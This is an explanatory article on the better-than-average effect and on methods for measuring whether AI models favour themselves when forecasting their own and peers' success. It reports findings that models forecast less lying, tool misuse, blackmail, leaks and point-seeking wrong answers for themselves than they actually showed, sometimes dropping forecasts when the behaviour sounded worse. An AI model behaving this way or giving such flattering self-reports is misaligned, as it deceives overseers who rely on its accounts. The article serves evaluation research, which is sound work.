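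Krizan and Suls (2008), in *Losing sight of oneself in the above-average effect*, tried to separate the vagueness of groups from egocentrism and focalism in four experiments. In the basic task, as described in Marginal Revolution's *The nature of ability bias* (2008), undergraduates listed a group of friends or acquaintances, picked one member and compared that person with the rest. Krizan and Suls varied whether the student belonged to the group. Students favoured the individual even when they themselves were part of the group being compared with that person, where egocentrism should have helped the group, and when the group was the target, where focalism should have helped it.

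These results suggest that the difference between an individual and a group is the main cause in such comparisons. It cannot be the only cause of the wider pattern, because the trivia players faced a single opponent and still expected to win the easy categories and lose the hard ones.

The gap shrinks when people compare themselves with a specific person instead of an average one. In work by Mark Alicke and others that Chambers and Windschitl review, people showed the strongest bias when comparing themselves with the average student, and a smaller bias when comparing themselves with a particular student they had met or seen on video. In a 1986 study by Linda Perloff and Barbara Fetzer, people thought they were at lower risk of misfortune than the average student but at about the same risk as a close friend or sibling. They gave the same estimates of their own risk in each case, so the gap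 appeared because they rated the average student's risk higher than the friend's or sibling's.

### The case for self-enhancement

The older explanation is that people rate themselves above average because they want to maintain a positive view of themselves, a motive called *self-enhancement*. For risks such as illness, the proposed motive is often to reduce anxiety. Either motive could lead people to rate themselves higher, rate others lower, or change which facts they treat as important.

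Chambers and Windschitl review several findings that defenders of this account cite. Alicke found in 1985 that people considered desirable traits more typical of themselves than of others, and undesirable traits less typical. In a study by William Klein, people who often engaged in a risky behaviour later rated it as less important to their risk than they had before. Alexander Rothman, Klein and Neil Weinstein gave people figures for the average person's risk of various misfortunes, some too high, some too low and some correct. People's estimates of their own risk rose and fell with these figures but tended to stay slightly below them. Unequal weights in a comparison would not alone explain why people tended to place their own risk below the average even when they estimated it separately.

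People may also rate themselves above others to make a good impression. *The bias in the bias* reports a meta-analysis showing that people are more optimistic about themselves relative to others when an event is more socially undesirable. In four experiments, this effect weakened when people had stronger assurances of anonymity, and reversed when they wanted to make a bad impression. Because these experiments changed people's motives directly, they are better evidence that people are trying to impress others than a preference for desirable traits is. But they measure what people are willing to report, which may differ from what they believe.

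Below-average ratings are hard for the motivational account to explain. Kruger's students considered the hard skills no less desirable or important than the easy ones, but still rated themselves worse than their classmates at them. The evidence from the repeat of his study is less clear, because the online workers did find the easy skills more desirable, at 8.7 out of 10 against 7.6. Korbmacher and colleagues therefore analysed desirability together with the other ratings. Each extra point in a worker's rating of their own skill, on a ten-point scale, went with ranking themselves about 7 percentile points higher, while each extra point of desirability went with 0.6. This comparison may understate the role of motives, since a wish to look good could have raised the workers' ratings of their own skill.

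Experiments on mood and anxiety have also failed to support some of the account's most direct predictions. If people rate themselves favourably to protect themselves from bad feelings, feeling bad should make them do it more. But in the studies Chambers and Windschitl reviewed, bad moods and anxiety reduced people's optimism about themselves relative to others. They knew of no experiment in which a threat to self-esteem increased the bias. They allowed that a more lasting wish to think well of oneself could have an effect that such short experiments would miss.

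The strongest sign that both explanations are partly right comes from asking people to rate themselves and the average person separately. In an earlier study, Kruger and Burrus had 50 students compare their chances of experiencing 28 events with those of the average student in their class. The students then rated their own chances and the average student's on separate seven-point scales. Positive numbers in the table mean that students considered themselves more likely than the average student to experience the events.

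| Type of event | Example | Direct comparison | Difference between separate ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common and desirable | Owning a car | +0.84 | +0.85 |
| Rare and desirable | Owning an airplane | −0.91 | +0.19 |
| Common and undesirable | Getting a speeding ticket | +0.26 | −0.32 |
| Rare and undesirable | Having a boating accident | −1.21 | −0.77 |

When students compared themselves directly with the average student, they thought they were more likely to experience common events, such as getting a speeding ticket, and less likely to experience rare ones, such as owning an airplane. When they rated themselves and others separately, every difference favoured them. They rated themselves more likely to experience desirable events and less likely to experience undesirable ones. The study with 101 students, which asked for separate percentages, found the same pattern. Those students rated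 themselves 8 points more likely than the median student to experience common desirable events and 4 points less likely to experience rare undesirable ones.

Rating themselves and the other person separately forces people to think about both, so Kruger and Burrus expected it to remove much of the egocentrism. The remaining differences seem to come from self-enhancement. But separate questions did not shrink every gap, as the figures for common desirable events show.

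For two of the four types of event, the same students looked pessimistic in one format and optimistic in the other. Kruger and Burrus suspect that both answers reflect something real. In their second study, students with higher self-esteem were more optimistic about themselves on both measures, with correlations of 0.24 for direct comparisons and 0.27 for separate ratings.

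## Asking about the model and its peers on equal terms

Researchers can control a comparison more tightly with an AI model than with a person. Most models keep no memory between sessions unless someone supplies it, so researchers can ask a model about itself in one session and about another model in the next without either answer affecting the other. They can repeat each question as often as they like. They can also tell the model that it is a different model and see whether its preferences change.

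### Changing only the subject of the question

The basic test collects two percentage forecasts for every task, each in a new session. One question might be "Out of 100 attempts at this task, how many would you get right?" and the other "Out of 100 attempts at this task, how many would Model B get right?" In a shared session, the model could adjust its second answer to fit its first, for example to avoid sounding boastful. Researchers can check for this by asking some of the questions in a shared session and seeing whether the gap between the forecasts changes. Asking for separate forecasts also avoids a direct comparison between the model and a peer, the kind of judgment in which people give one side too much weight.

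Changing only the subject of a question is harder than it looks. Blandfort and Pawar's original question about the model asked in how many of 100 situations "you" would do something. The matching question asked about 100 capable AI agents that had each faced the same situation, but it also had an extra introduction. Both questions described the situation as happening to "you", so a model might have imagined itself in both cases.

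Blandfort and Pawar therefore tried several versions on six models. Changing only the subject of the final question gave almost the same accuracy as the original generic question. The difference between the original pair was therefore not explained by the introduction or the switch from situations to agents. In another pair, they rewrote the description in the third person, so that "you" appeared only in the final question about the model itself. This pair gives the cleanest comparison, but the rewording made the forecasts less informative. The correlation between the generic forecasts and the models' actual behaviour fell from an already weak 0.19 to 0.06.

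Two questions that differ only in their subject can still prompt different kinds of answer. Blandfort and Pawar asked models about behaviour such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objects. When the question was about "you", models tended to state a policy ("I would not"), and 72% of their answers were exactly 0. When only the subject changed, to AI agents in general, they were more likely to estimate a frequency, and 49% of answers were 0. A question about success could have a similar effect, with models declaring that they would solve the task instead of estimating how often they would. If answers cluster at 0 or 100 for one subject but not the other, the model may have treated the two questions differently.

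### Choosing the peers

Whether a model overplaces itself depends on its peers' success rate, which researchers can measure for one named model or a list of models. "AI models in general" have no definite success rate, because it is unclear which models count. Asking about them also compares an individual with a vague group, and people favour the individual in such comparisons even when that individual is a stranger. Asking for a separate forecast for each model on a specific list avoids both problems.

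However, a peer's name carries a reputation that may affect how a model rates it. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a blog post for ten titles, then having all three pick the best post for each title. Without authors' names, Gemini picked its own post 45% of the time. With the correct names, it did so 11% of the time, while Claude's votes for its own posts rose from 47% to 60%. When GPT-4o's posts carried Claude's name, Gemini chose them 61% of the time. Ten titles are too few to measure the effects precisely, but the effects were large and did not always favour the judge. If a model rates itself above one famous peer and level with another of the same ability, the peers' names are a likely reason.

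Models may also know little about a peer's results. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested this with Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking challenges with published success rates for 20 AI agents. When models had to estimate each agent's success rate without seeing any other results, GPT-5.1 was off by 18.9 percentage points on average and Claude Opus 4.1 by 13.4. Always guessing the average of the other agents' rates would have given an average error of 20.0 points.

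When Lorenz and Fritz supplied descriptions and the other 19 agents' results, the errors fell to 4.5 and 4.9 points. Some of the descriptions mentioned how well an agent had done, which may have helped. Numbers alone were not enough, since the correlation between the two models' estimates and the true rates was −0.22 when the names of the agents and the benchmark were hidden, compared with 0.97 when everything was shown. The method also worked for agents whose results appeared after the forecasting model's training data ended, with errors of 5.3 and 6.7 points. A model can therefore estimate the success of a system it has never encountered if it is told how similar systems have done.

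Without that help, a model may base its forecast for its peers on older systems. If it takes "AI models in general" to mean the models of two years ago, that forecast will probably be too low, and the model will seem to overplace itself when its information is only out of date. Its information about itself can be out of date too. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the training cutoff dates that models give with the dates their developers give. Claude Sonnet 4 gave April 2024 when the developer's date was January 2025, and Grok 4 gave October 2023 when the developer's date was November 2024. A model that dates itself too early may underestimate itself as well as its peers, so the two errors could bias the comparison in either direction.

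A model can also have information from after the cutoff date its developer gives. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that the date may apply only to the main training data, while examples of users' preferences that the developer collected later can contain newer information. A product's hidden instructions can also contain newer information. Those in Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned the January 2025 presidential inauguration, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

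Models are also more familiar with some peers than with others of the same age. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) tested whether models could identify which model family had produced a response. Most struggled with families other than their own but did moderately well with GPT, probably because its outputs are common in other models' training data.

Researchers can find out what a model knows about a peer by asking it, in a separate session, who made the peer, when it came out and how it scored on well-known tests. They can also include one peer released before the model's training cutoff and one released after it. A gap that appears only with the newer peer probably comes from missing information. To supply that information, researchers can give the model short descriptions of itself and each peer, all in the same format. If the descriptions include test scores, the forecasts will partly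 measure how well the model reads those scores, so it helps to run the test both with and without them.

The model also needs to know which model it is. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer as their own, most often OpenAI. In *STEMMA* (2026), models that misidentified themselves mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Both studies used prompts designed to draw out hidden information or inconsistencies, so such mistakes may be rarer in ordinary use. But a simple leading question can also produce them. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash which version of Claude they were, and both readily answered Claude 2.0.

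If a small company's model mistakes itself for ChatGPT and is asked about ChatGPT as a peer, it is rating what it takes to be itself both times. Researchers couldn't learn from a gap of zero between those ratings how the model compares itself with others. They should therefore ask each model which model it is before the test. If they tell the model its identity, they should do so in the questions about its peers as well as in those about itself.

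### The same tasks, tools and effort

A model's success rate depends on the conditions it works under. Lorenz and Fritz reproduce results from BountyBench, another security benchmark, on which OpenAI's o3 fixed 90% of software vulnerabilities in the company's Codex coding tool. With the same reasoning setting, o3 fixed only 35% in a simpler agent that could only type commands. A model that forecasts 90% for o3 could therefore be exactly right or 55 points too high, depending on which set-up the forecast was for.

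The question about the model and the question about its peer should state the same tools, time limit and number of attempts, and researchers should test both models under those conditions. If adding a sentence about tools changes the model's forecast for its peer much more than its forecast for itself, the earlier forecasts were probably based on different conditions.

The amount of reasoning is one of these conditions. Blandfort and Pawar treated the same model with reasoning on and with reasoning off as two models, because the setting changed how it behaved and whether it would answer some questions. A forecast made with reasoning off is weak evidence of the success rate with reasoning on.

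The model should also do the same amount of work before each forecast, because answering questions can change its estimate of how many it will get right. A reasoning model might work through a task when asked about itself but rely on a general impression when asked about a peer. Researchers can check for this by comparing the reasoning in both cases, or at least its length, if they can see it. If the sessions about the model itself are much longer or contain finished solutions, the test compares two different kinds of estimate.

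### Varying the wording and recording missing answers

When a question mentions two models, the order of their names can affect the answer. Blandfort and Pawar reversed the order of the two options in half of their comparison questions, so that a preference for whichever came first would cancel out. Order can also affect answers about a list of peers, so researchers can shuffle the list for each session.

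Each question also needs several wordings, since any one of them may have an odd effect on a particular model. Blandfort and Pawar once put a question about tool misuse into slang and added that models do this all the time. One model, which had answered 0% throughout, began giving varied and somewhat accurate answers. The other models kept answering 0% or gave answers unrelated to their behaviour. A researcher who had tried only the first model might have thought that slang produces honest answers. It is safer to choose the wordings on a practice set of tasks, fix them, and then run the real test once. If the gap changes sign between wordings that mean the same thing, it does not reflect a stable opinion about the two models.

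Refusals alone can create a gap between a model's forecasts for itself and for a peer. Suppose a model forecasts 90% for easy tasks and 50% for hard ones, whether the question is about itself or the peer. If half the tasks are easy, both averages are 70%. But if the model declines to rate the peer on the easy tasks, its average forecast for the peer drops to 50%, and it appears to favour itself by 20 points. Researchers should calculate the gap only from tasks with both forecasts, and report how many tasks they left out and which settings caused the refusals. Claude Sonnet 5 refused one of Blandfort and Pawar's questions with reasoning switched off but answered it with reasoning on.

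An evaluation should also record constant answers. A model that gives 85% for every task and every model shows no gap between its forecasts for itself and for its peers, but it may simply be defaulting to one number. Including some almost impossible tasks and some trivial ones will expose this. If the forecasts are the same for both kinds of task, a small gap isn't evidence that the forecasts are fair.

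### Reversing the comparison

Researchers may also want to ask for the comparison directly, because people often ask about models that way. This brings back focalism, the tendency to give extra weight to whichever side the question is about. Researchers can estimate and remove this effect by asking both how the model compares with its peers and how its peers compare with it.

Let G1 be the answer to "How many points better are you than Model B?" and G2 the answer to "How many points better is Model B than you?" The instructions should explicitly allow negative answers, since both questions imply that the first model is better. Suppose the model considers itself *s* points better than Model B, and the wording adds *f* points to whichever model is the target. Then:

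G1 = s + f

G2 = −s + f

Adding the two equations cancels *s*, and subtracting them cancels *f*:

focal effect: f = (G1 + G2) / 2

self-advantage: s = (G1 − G2) / 2

If the model answers +12 and −2, the focal effect is (12 − 2)/2 = 5 points and the self-advantage is (12 + 2)/2 = 7. The table shows how misleading the first answer can be on its own.

| G1 | G2 | Focal effect | Self-advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
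| +12 | −2 | 5 | 7 |
| +7 | −7 | 0 | 7 |
| +5 | +5 | 5 | 0 |
| +3 | −13 | −5 | 8 |

A model that answers +5 both times seems to think it is better than Model B when asked the first question, but its answer to the reversed question favors Model B by the same amount. A model that answers +3 and −13 gives itself the largest advantage in the table, although its first answer is the smallest. Its focal effect is negative, like that of people on hard tasks, where the target of a comparison looks worse. Easy and hard tasks therefore need separate calculations, because their focal effects may cancel out when combined.

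The self-advantage reflects only the model's own estimates, so researchers subtract the measured difference in success to get overplacement. If the model solves 61% of the tasks and Model B solves 57%, a self-advantage of 7 points includes 3 points of overplacement. If the model is actually 10 points better, the same self-advantage means it places itself 3 points too low.

This calculation assumes that the wording has the same effect in both directions. Suppose the model rates itself 5 points above Model B, and the wording adds 7 points when the model itself is the target but only 3 when Model B is. The answers would again be +12 and −2, and the formula would give a self-advantage of 7 instead of 5. People's answers show this kind of imbalance. The separate forecasts provide a check, because neither has a target and a referent. If the own forecast is only 5 points above the peer forecast,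 the wording probably had unequal effects in the two directions, or the model uses different information when comparing than when forecasting.

Asking the model to compare two other models helps show how much of its error is specific to questions about itself. Suppose the same model answers +9 when asked how many points better Model C is than Model B, and −1 when the question is reversed. The focal effect is 4 points, close to the 5 points found in questions about itself, so the wording seems to have about the same effect whichever models are compared. With that effect removed, the model rates C 5 points above B. If B and C solve the same number of tasks, the model has made a 5-point error in a comparison that doesn't involve itself. Overplacing itself by 7 points would then look like little more than its usual inaccuracy about AI models. A single pair could be unusual, so this baseline should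 include several.

Other models' forecasts can also serve as a baseline. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) tested whether models are too optimistic about their own research ideas. For each idea, the researchers measured how far the proposing model's prediction exceeded its usual prediction for an idea that worked that well, and compared this with the predictions of four other models for the same idea. If an idea merely looks promising, all five models should be optimistic about it. Models were only 0.01 standard deviations more optimistic about their own ideas than the others were, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to +0.08. The test covered eight small machine-learning problems and concerned the quality of a model's ideas rather than its chance of completing a task, but the same method can be applied to forecasts of task success. If four other models also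 expect Model A to beat Model B by 7 points, Model A's own forecast of that gap needs no special explanation.

### Changing the stated author of an answer

The comparisons so far involve two different models, which may differ in ability. Another approach keeps a piece of work the same and changes only who appears to have written it.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) does this by placing the same answer on either side of a conversation. A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or its own. The researchers took questions from MMLU, an exam-style test with four options per question, and inserted an answer in either the model's turn or the user's. They then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. They repeated this for all four options, so the model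 had not chosen the answers, and three-quarters of them were wrong.

The researchers tested six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave the word "true" when asked whether the answer was right, as a percentage the model stated, and as a rating from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to a number. They repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, and also tested the open models on mathematics problems (GSM8K), questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and a version of MMLU without answer options. The table shows how many percentage points higher the average confidence was when the answer appeared in the model's own turn.

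| Measure of confidence | MMLU, open models | MMLU, GPT-5.2 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU without options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 | 7.6 | 19.5 | 9.4 | 7.5 |
| Percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 | 10.1 | 8.0 | 16.5 |
| Words | 26.8 | 22.2 | 13.5 | 10.9 | 19.6 |

The results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 70B was only 1.5 points more confident in its "own" answers when it gave its confidence as a percentage, while Qwen3 30B was 46 points more confident when it gave its confidence in words.

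Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, it added up to 198–315% when the answers appeared in the model's turn and 135–243% when they appeared in the user's. Models were therefore overconfident in both cases, but much more so when the answers were presented as their own. This is the opposite of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats an answer's presence in its own turn as evidence that the answer is right, since it would otherwise have written something else.

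The other author in this experiment was a user, so the results do not show that models trust their own answers more than those of other AI models. No version left the author out, so the results also do not show how much of the gap comes from models trusting themselves and how much from distrusting users. Still, the layout of the conversation could account for a difference of 10 or 20 points if a researcher asks a model to rate its own answer straight after giving it, but pastes another model's answer into the user's turn.

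*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared how models rated themselves and other AI models, including with authorship hidden. To remove differences in writing style, ten models each picked 20 story elements, such as events and characters, from a fixed set of 200 instead of writing anything. Each model did this 30 times. The models then rated all 300 selections on a seven-point scale without knowing who had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average, but this preference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and excluded two models whose ratings varied too little. On each criterion, such as originality, those two models put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores.

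For each model, Chae and colleagues then found 40 pairs of selections that the model had rated about equally, one its own and the other from another model. They showed it these selections again, labelled as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The table gives the average ratings.

| Actual source | Labelled as its own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 4.92 | 4.50 |
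| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the rating by about 0.4 points, while the work's true source made almost no difference. All ten models gave higher ratings under the "own" label. Compared with ratings of unlabeled work, ratings went up when the work was labeled as the model's own and down when it was labeled as another model's. The labels did not name any model, so reputation cannot explain the change.

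These were judgements of taste about finished work, but they suggest that a model can favour itself because of what a prompt says about authorship, even if it would not favour its own work without being told who wrote it. Models are poor at recognising their own work anyway. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models that had to name which of ten models had written a text were correct about 10% of the time, no better than chance. Only four or five of the ten ever named themselves.

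### Telling a model that it is a different model

Researchers can also keep the peers the same and change the model's idea of itself. Lehr and colleagues discovered this approach by accident. They gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to write one of two AI models' names next to each. On the public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 matched their own names with pleasant words and a rival's with unpleasant ones for an average of 87% to 98% of the words. But GPT-4o's preference for itself disappeared when the researchers used the programming interface for developers.

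The likely reason was that the programming interface lacked the sentence that apparently opened GPT-4o's hidden instructions on the website and identified it as ChatGPT. Without that sentence, the model had no clear link between "GPT" and itself. Lehr and colleagues then told the model either its true identity or that of the rival in the comparison, running 240 new sessions for each version. The table shows the percentage of words that favoured the model's real name, where 50% means no preference.

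| Model | Rival | No identity | True identity | Rival's identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Gemini | 52.7 | 94.3 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o | Claude | 51.3 | 91.2 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT | – | 98.9 | 55.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude | – | 89.5 | 11.8 |

In three of the four comparisons, the preference reversed to match the assigned identity. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which showed no significant preference between Gemini and GPT when told it was ChatGPT. Four open model families also favoured their true identity when the researchers stated it, and this preference shrank or reversed when the researchers stated a false one.

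Lehr and colleagues checked several other explanations. The instruction "You are not ChatGPT" did not produce the same preference and often increased the preference for the other model, so the effect did not come merely from the name bringing pleasant words to mind. Models also favoured "Kingo", an AI model the researchers had made up, when told that they were Kingo, so reputation could not account for all of the preference.

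The models might also have been playing a role. Telling them to be neutral and unbiased barely reduced the preference, but this doesn't rule out role-playing, since a model could keep playing ChatGPT while trying to be neutral. Better evidence against role-playing comes from a version that replaced the names with "me" and "not me" and assigned no identity. Both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash still matched "me" with the pleasant words.

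Matching words is a long way from forecasting success, but one of the later experiments came closer. The researchers posed as a hospital choosing a medical chatbot and asked how safe it would be, on a seven-point scale. GPT-4o gave these average ratings:

| Assigned identity | GPT-powered chatbot | Gemini-powered chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.77 | 4.61 |
| Gemini | 4.57 | 5.12 |

The arithmetic for reversed questions works here too. GPT-4o favoured the chatbot that matched its assigned identity by 0.15 points as ChatGPT and by 0.55 as Gemini. The average, 0.35, is its preference for its assigned identity. Half the difference, 0.20, is its preference for the Gemini-powered chatbot regardless of identity. The same calculation for Gemini 2.0 Flash gives a preference of 0.14 for its assigned identity and 0.19 for the GPT-powered chatbot. Each model therefore favoured its assigned identity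 and, apart from that, slightly favoured its rival's technology. Testing Gemini only under its true identity would have shown that it rated the GPT-powered chatbot slightly higher, but would have missed its bias towards its assigned identity.

The 24 tests of this kind also covered job candidates and security software. In 20 of them, the models significantly favoured the option that matched their assigned identity. The differences were often less than a quarter of a point.

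A test of success forecasts could use the same design. Researchers would tell Model A that it is Model A in half the sessions and Model B in the other half, and ask it to forecast both models' success each time. They would need both identities because a forecast that follows the assigned name is not necessarily biased. A weak model that is told it is a strong one can reasonably raise its forecast for itself. But its forecast for each named model should stay the same, since being told "you are Model B" gives it no new information about how good Model B is. If the forecast for each name rises whenever the model is given that name, the increase cannot come from the model's knowledge of its own abilities, which are the same under both names.

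## What side-by-side tests of AI models have found

When Blandfort and Pawar asked AI models to forecast accuracy on exam questions, the models underestimated their own accuracy by an average of 8 percentage points. Their forecasts for "capable AI agents in general" averaged 7 points lower still. This gap resembles the better-than-average effect, although the models did not overestimate themselves on average.

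### Forecasts of accuracy

Blandfort and Pawar tested nine models from six companies between June and August 2026. They ran the three most capable (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) with and without reasoning and counted each setting as a separate model, for a total of twelve.

For the accuracy test, the models answered 20 multiple-choice questions in each of 57 MMLU subjects. They forecast accuracy in two ways. In one, a model read a description of the test and the subject and gave a single percentage. In the other, it saw the questions one at a time and gave a forecast for each, and the researchers averaged these forecasts. The table shows the average results, in percentage points, for 23 subjects that the researchers set aside until they had settled their methods.

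| What the model saw | Own forecast minus own accuracy | Peer forecast minus own accuracy | Gap between forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description | −8 | −15 | +7 |
| The actual questions | +7 | +5 | +2 |

Both comparisons use the answering model's own accuracy, because nobody can measure the accuracy of "capable AI agents in general". Based on these averages, a model that gets 80% of the questions right would forecast 72% for itself and 65% for AI agents in general. After seeing the questions, it would forecast 87% for itself and 85% for AI agents in general.

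The models therefore favoured themselves most when they were underestimating themselves. When they overestimated themselves, they rated other agents almost as highly.

Whether the 7-point gap is overplacement depends on which agents the models compared themselves with. If these were models like the twelve in the test, the average overplacement would be the full 7 points, because real differences within such a group average out to zero. If they were older or weaker systems, a lower forecast for them could have been correct.

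There are other reasons for caution. Blandfort and Pawar wrote down 13 predictions before looking at the final results, but they added this comparison afterwards. They describe it as exploratory evidence about levels, and their confidence intervals for it cover only harmful behaviours, not accuracy. They also report the gap as an average, so a few models could account for most of it. The extra introduction to the question about AI agents in general could also have changed the level of the forecasts, though it made little difference to how well they tracked behaviour.

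### Forecasts of harmful behaviour

The other eight evaluations measured behaviour instead of accuracy, and in six of them a high rate is bad. The table shows the same comparisons for those six. Because of rounding, some gaps are a point off the difference between the numbers beside them.

| Behaviour | Own forecast minus own rate | Peer forecast minus own rate | Gap | Gap when the model saw the test items |
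|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer when a user disagrees | −8 | +5 | −13 | −8 |
| Choosing a wrong answer that earns more points | −2 | +31 | −32 | −5 |
| Breaking an airline's rules for a customer | −12 | −5 | −6 | −8 |
| Misusing a tool under pressure | −42 | −35 | −6 | −11 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 | −14 | −13 |
| Blackmail, leaks and similar harm when its goal is under threat | −33 | −17 | −17 | −15 |

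When models had only a description of the test, they forecast on average 15 points less bad behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general (95% interval 11 to 19). When they saw the test items, the difference was 9 points (interval 7 to 12).

Asking about "you" lowered forecasts of bad behaviour and raised forecasts of accuracy, and both changes flatter the model. Another test measured whether models treat job or loan applicants differently by race, sex or age, where neither a higher nor a lower number is clearly flattering. There, the gap was only 3 points when models saw a description of the test and zero when they saw its items.

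A model's forecast for itself can be more flattering than its forecast for other agents and also more accurate. Models underestimated how often they would choose a wrong answer for extra points by only 2 percentage points, while their forecasts for agents in general were 31 percentage points above the models' own actual rates. If the twelve entries are typical of capable AI agents, the large error was in the forecasts for other agents. For tool misuse, both forecasts were far too low, and they differed by only 6 percentage points, which was small compared with either error.

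Some of the models' forecasts for themselves were probably low because a higher forecast would have meant admitting to bad behaviour. In an additional experiment, Blandfort and Pawar explained exactly how they measured whether a model chose wrong answers to earn points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average forecast for itself fell from 75% to zero, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell from 44% to 8%. The extra information should have helped the models predict the behaviour, but it also made the behaviour sound worse. This pressure is probably weaker when models forecast their exam accuracy, because a low score means admitting only to mistakes.

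### Whether the self-forecasts contain extra information

A model that rates itself higher might have information about itself that it lacks about other agents. If so, its forecasts for itself should also follow its own results more closely. Blandfort and Pawar tested this by correlating forecasts with measured rates across the parts of each evaluation, such as the 23 exam subjects. A correlation of 1 would mean the forecasts rose and fell exactly in line with the model's results.

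When models saw the test items, their forecasts had an average correlation with actual results, across all nine evaluations, of 0.24 when asked about themselves and 0.28 when asked about AI agents in general. The difference was not statistically significant. When models saw only a description, the correlations were 0.04 and 0.16. Other models' forecasts predicted a model's results better than its own forecasts did. The average of the other models' forecasts of their own results, made from the test items, had a correlation of 0.35 with that model's results.

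Forecasting exam accuracy was a weak test of self-knowledge because mostly the same subjects were hard for all the models. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation between subjects was specific to a model. A model's accuracy correlated at 0.83 with the average accuracy of the other models. It correlated at 0.43 with the model's forecasts for itself and 0.40 with its forecasts for agents in general, both based on the actual questions.

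Models differed much more in how they treated job and loan applicants, but the two kinds of forecast did equally well there too, at 0.26. On two airline customer-service tests, forecasts about "you" had correlations 0.20 higher than forecasts about agents in general. The final results included only seven tasks from each of those tests, too few to tell a real advantage from chance.

These correlations also ignore how high the forecasts are overall. A model that correctly forecast a 10-point lead over its peers in every subject would get no credit for it. The results therefore suggest that models can predict little about their particular strengths and weaknesses, but leave open whether they can roughly estimate how capable they are overall.

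More capable models were not clearly better at forecasting. On the four evaluations suited to the comparison, forecasts from the test items had a correlation of 0.36 for the three leading models and 0.32 for the smaller ones. Showing a model its own past results raised the correlation from 0.04 to 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 when it made the forecasts from the same record, so the useful information was in the record, and another model could use it at least as well.

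Blandfort and Pawar also trained each of four models on records of its own behaviour. The models became better at predicting their behaviour, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described how they had acted before training. The improvement did not carry over broadly to other tests.

### Forecasts for named models

In a smaller experiment, Blandfort and Pawar referred to models by name instead of as "capable AI agents in general". Each of the six smaller models forecast the exam accuracy of all six, including itself, from descriptions of the subjects. The table shows the correlation between the forecasts for each model and its actual accuracy across subjects. The last column shows the average of the other five forecasters' correlations.

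| Model that the forecasts were about | Its own forecasts | The other five models' forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.05 | −0.13 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.07 | 0.13 |

On average, the models predicted their own pattern of accuracy about as well as the other models did (0.16 against 0.15). The other five models were all better than Llama 3.3 at predicting which subjects it would do well in.

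Correlations don't depend on the level of the forecasts, so they don't show whether a model predicted that it would beat its rivals. Blandfort and Pawar have published both the models' forecasts and their measured results, so calculating overplacement may not require a new experiment.

When asked about tool misuse, every model gave the same denial for every named model, including rivals, but gave more varied answers about AI agents in general. The models therefore judged any particular model more favourably than AI agents as a group, much as people favour a randomly chosen individual over the group the individual belongs to. Part of the gap on harmful behaviour between "you" and "AI agents in general" could come from comparing one model with a vague group. If so, that part would appear even if the one model were a rival. Working out how much of the 7-point gap in accuracy forecasts has this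 cause would require forecasts for named models on the same questions.

When the models saw the actual exam questions, they forecast their own accuracy better than a rival's, with average correlations between forecast and accuracy of 0.41 and 0.21. This may not show self-knowledge, because forecasts for rivals correlated more strongly with the forecaster's own accuracy (0.28) than with the rival's. The likely explanation is that a model starts working on a question when it reads it, and uses its own difficulty with the question to judge how hard it will be for anyone.

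This resembles egocentrism in people, but here it would make self-favouring harder to detect, because a model that bases its forecast for a rival on its own attempt will give the two of them more similar forecasts. That may be why the gap in accuracy forecasts shrank from 7 points to 2 when models saw the questions. The evidence is tentative, because these correlations come from the subjects that the researchers used to develop their methods, and the models' advantage in predicting themselves almost disappeared on the final 23 subjects.

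### Comparisons with imagined people

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B imitated their human peers, who were an expert, a layman and a randomly chosen person. Each model played all three roles on sets of ten science questions.

The researchers' score subtracts the model's overestimation of itself from its overestimation in the role. The overplacement formula used so far subtracts in the opposite order. With the researchers' signs reversed to match, all three models placed themselves too low compared with experts and too high compared with laymen. GPT-4o and Llama 3 also placed themselves too high compared with a randomly chosen person, while Claude 3's score was close to zero.

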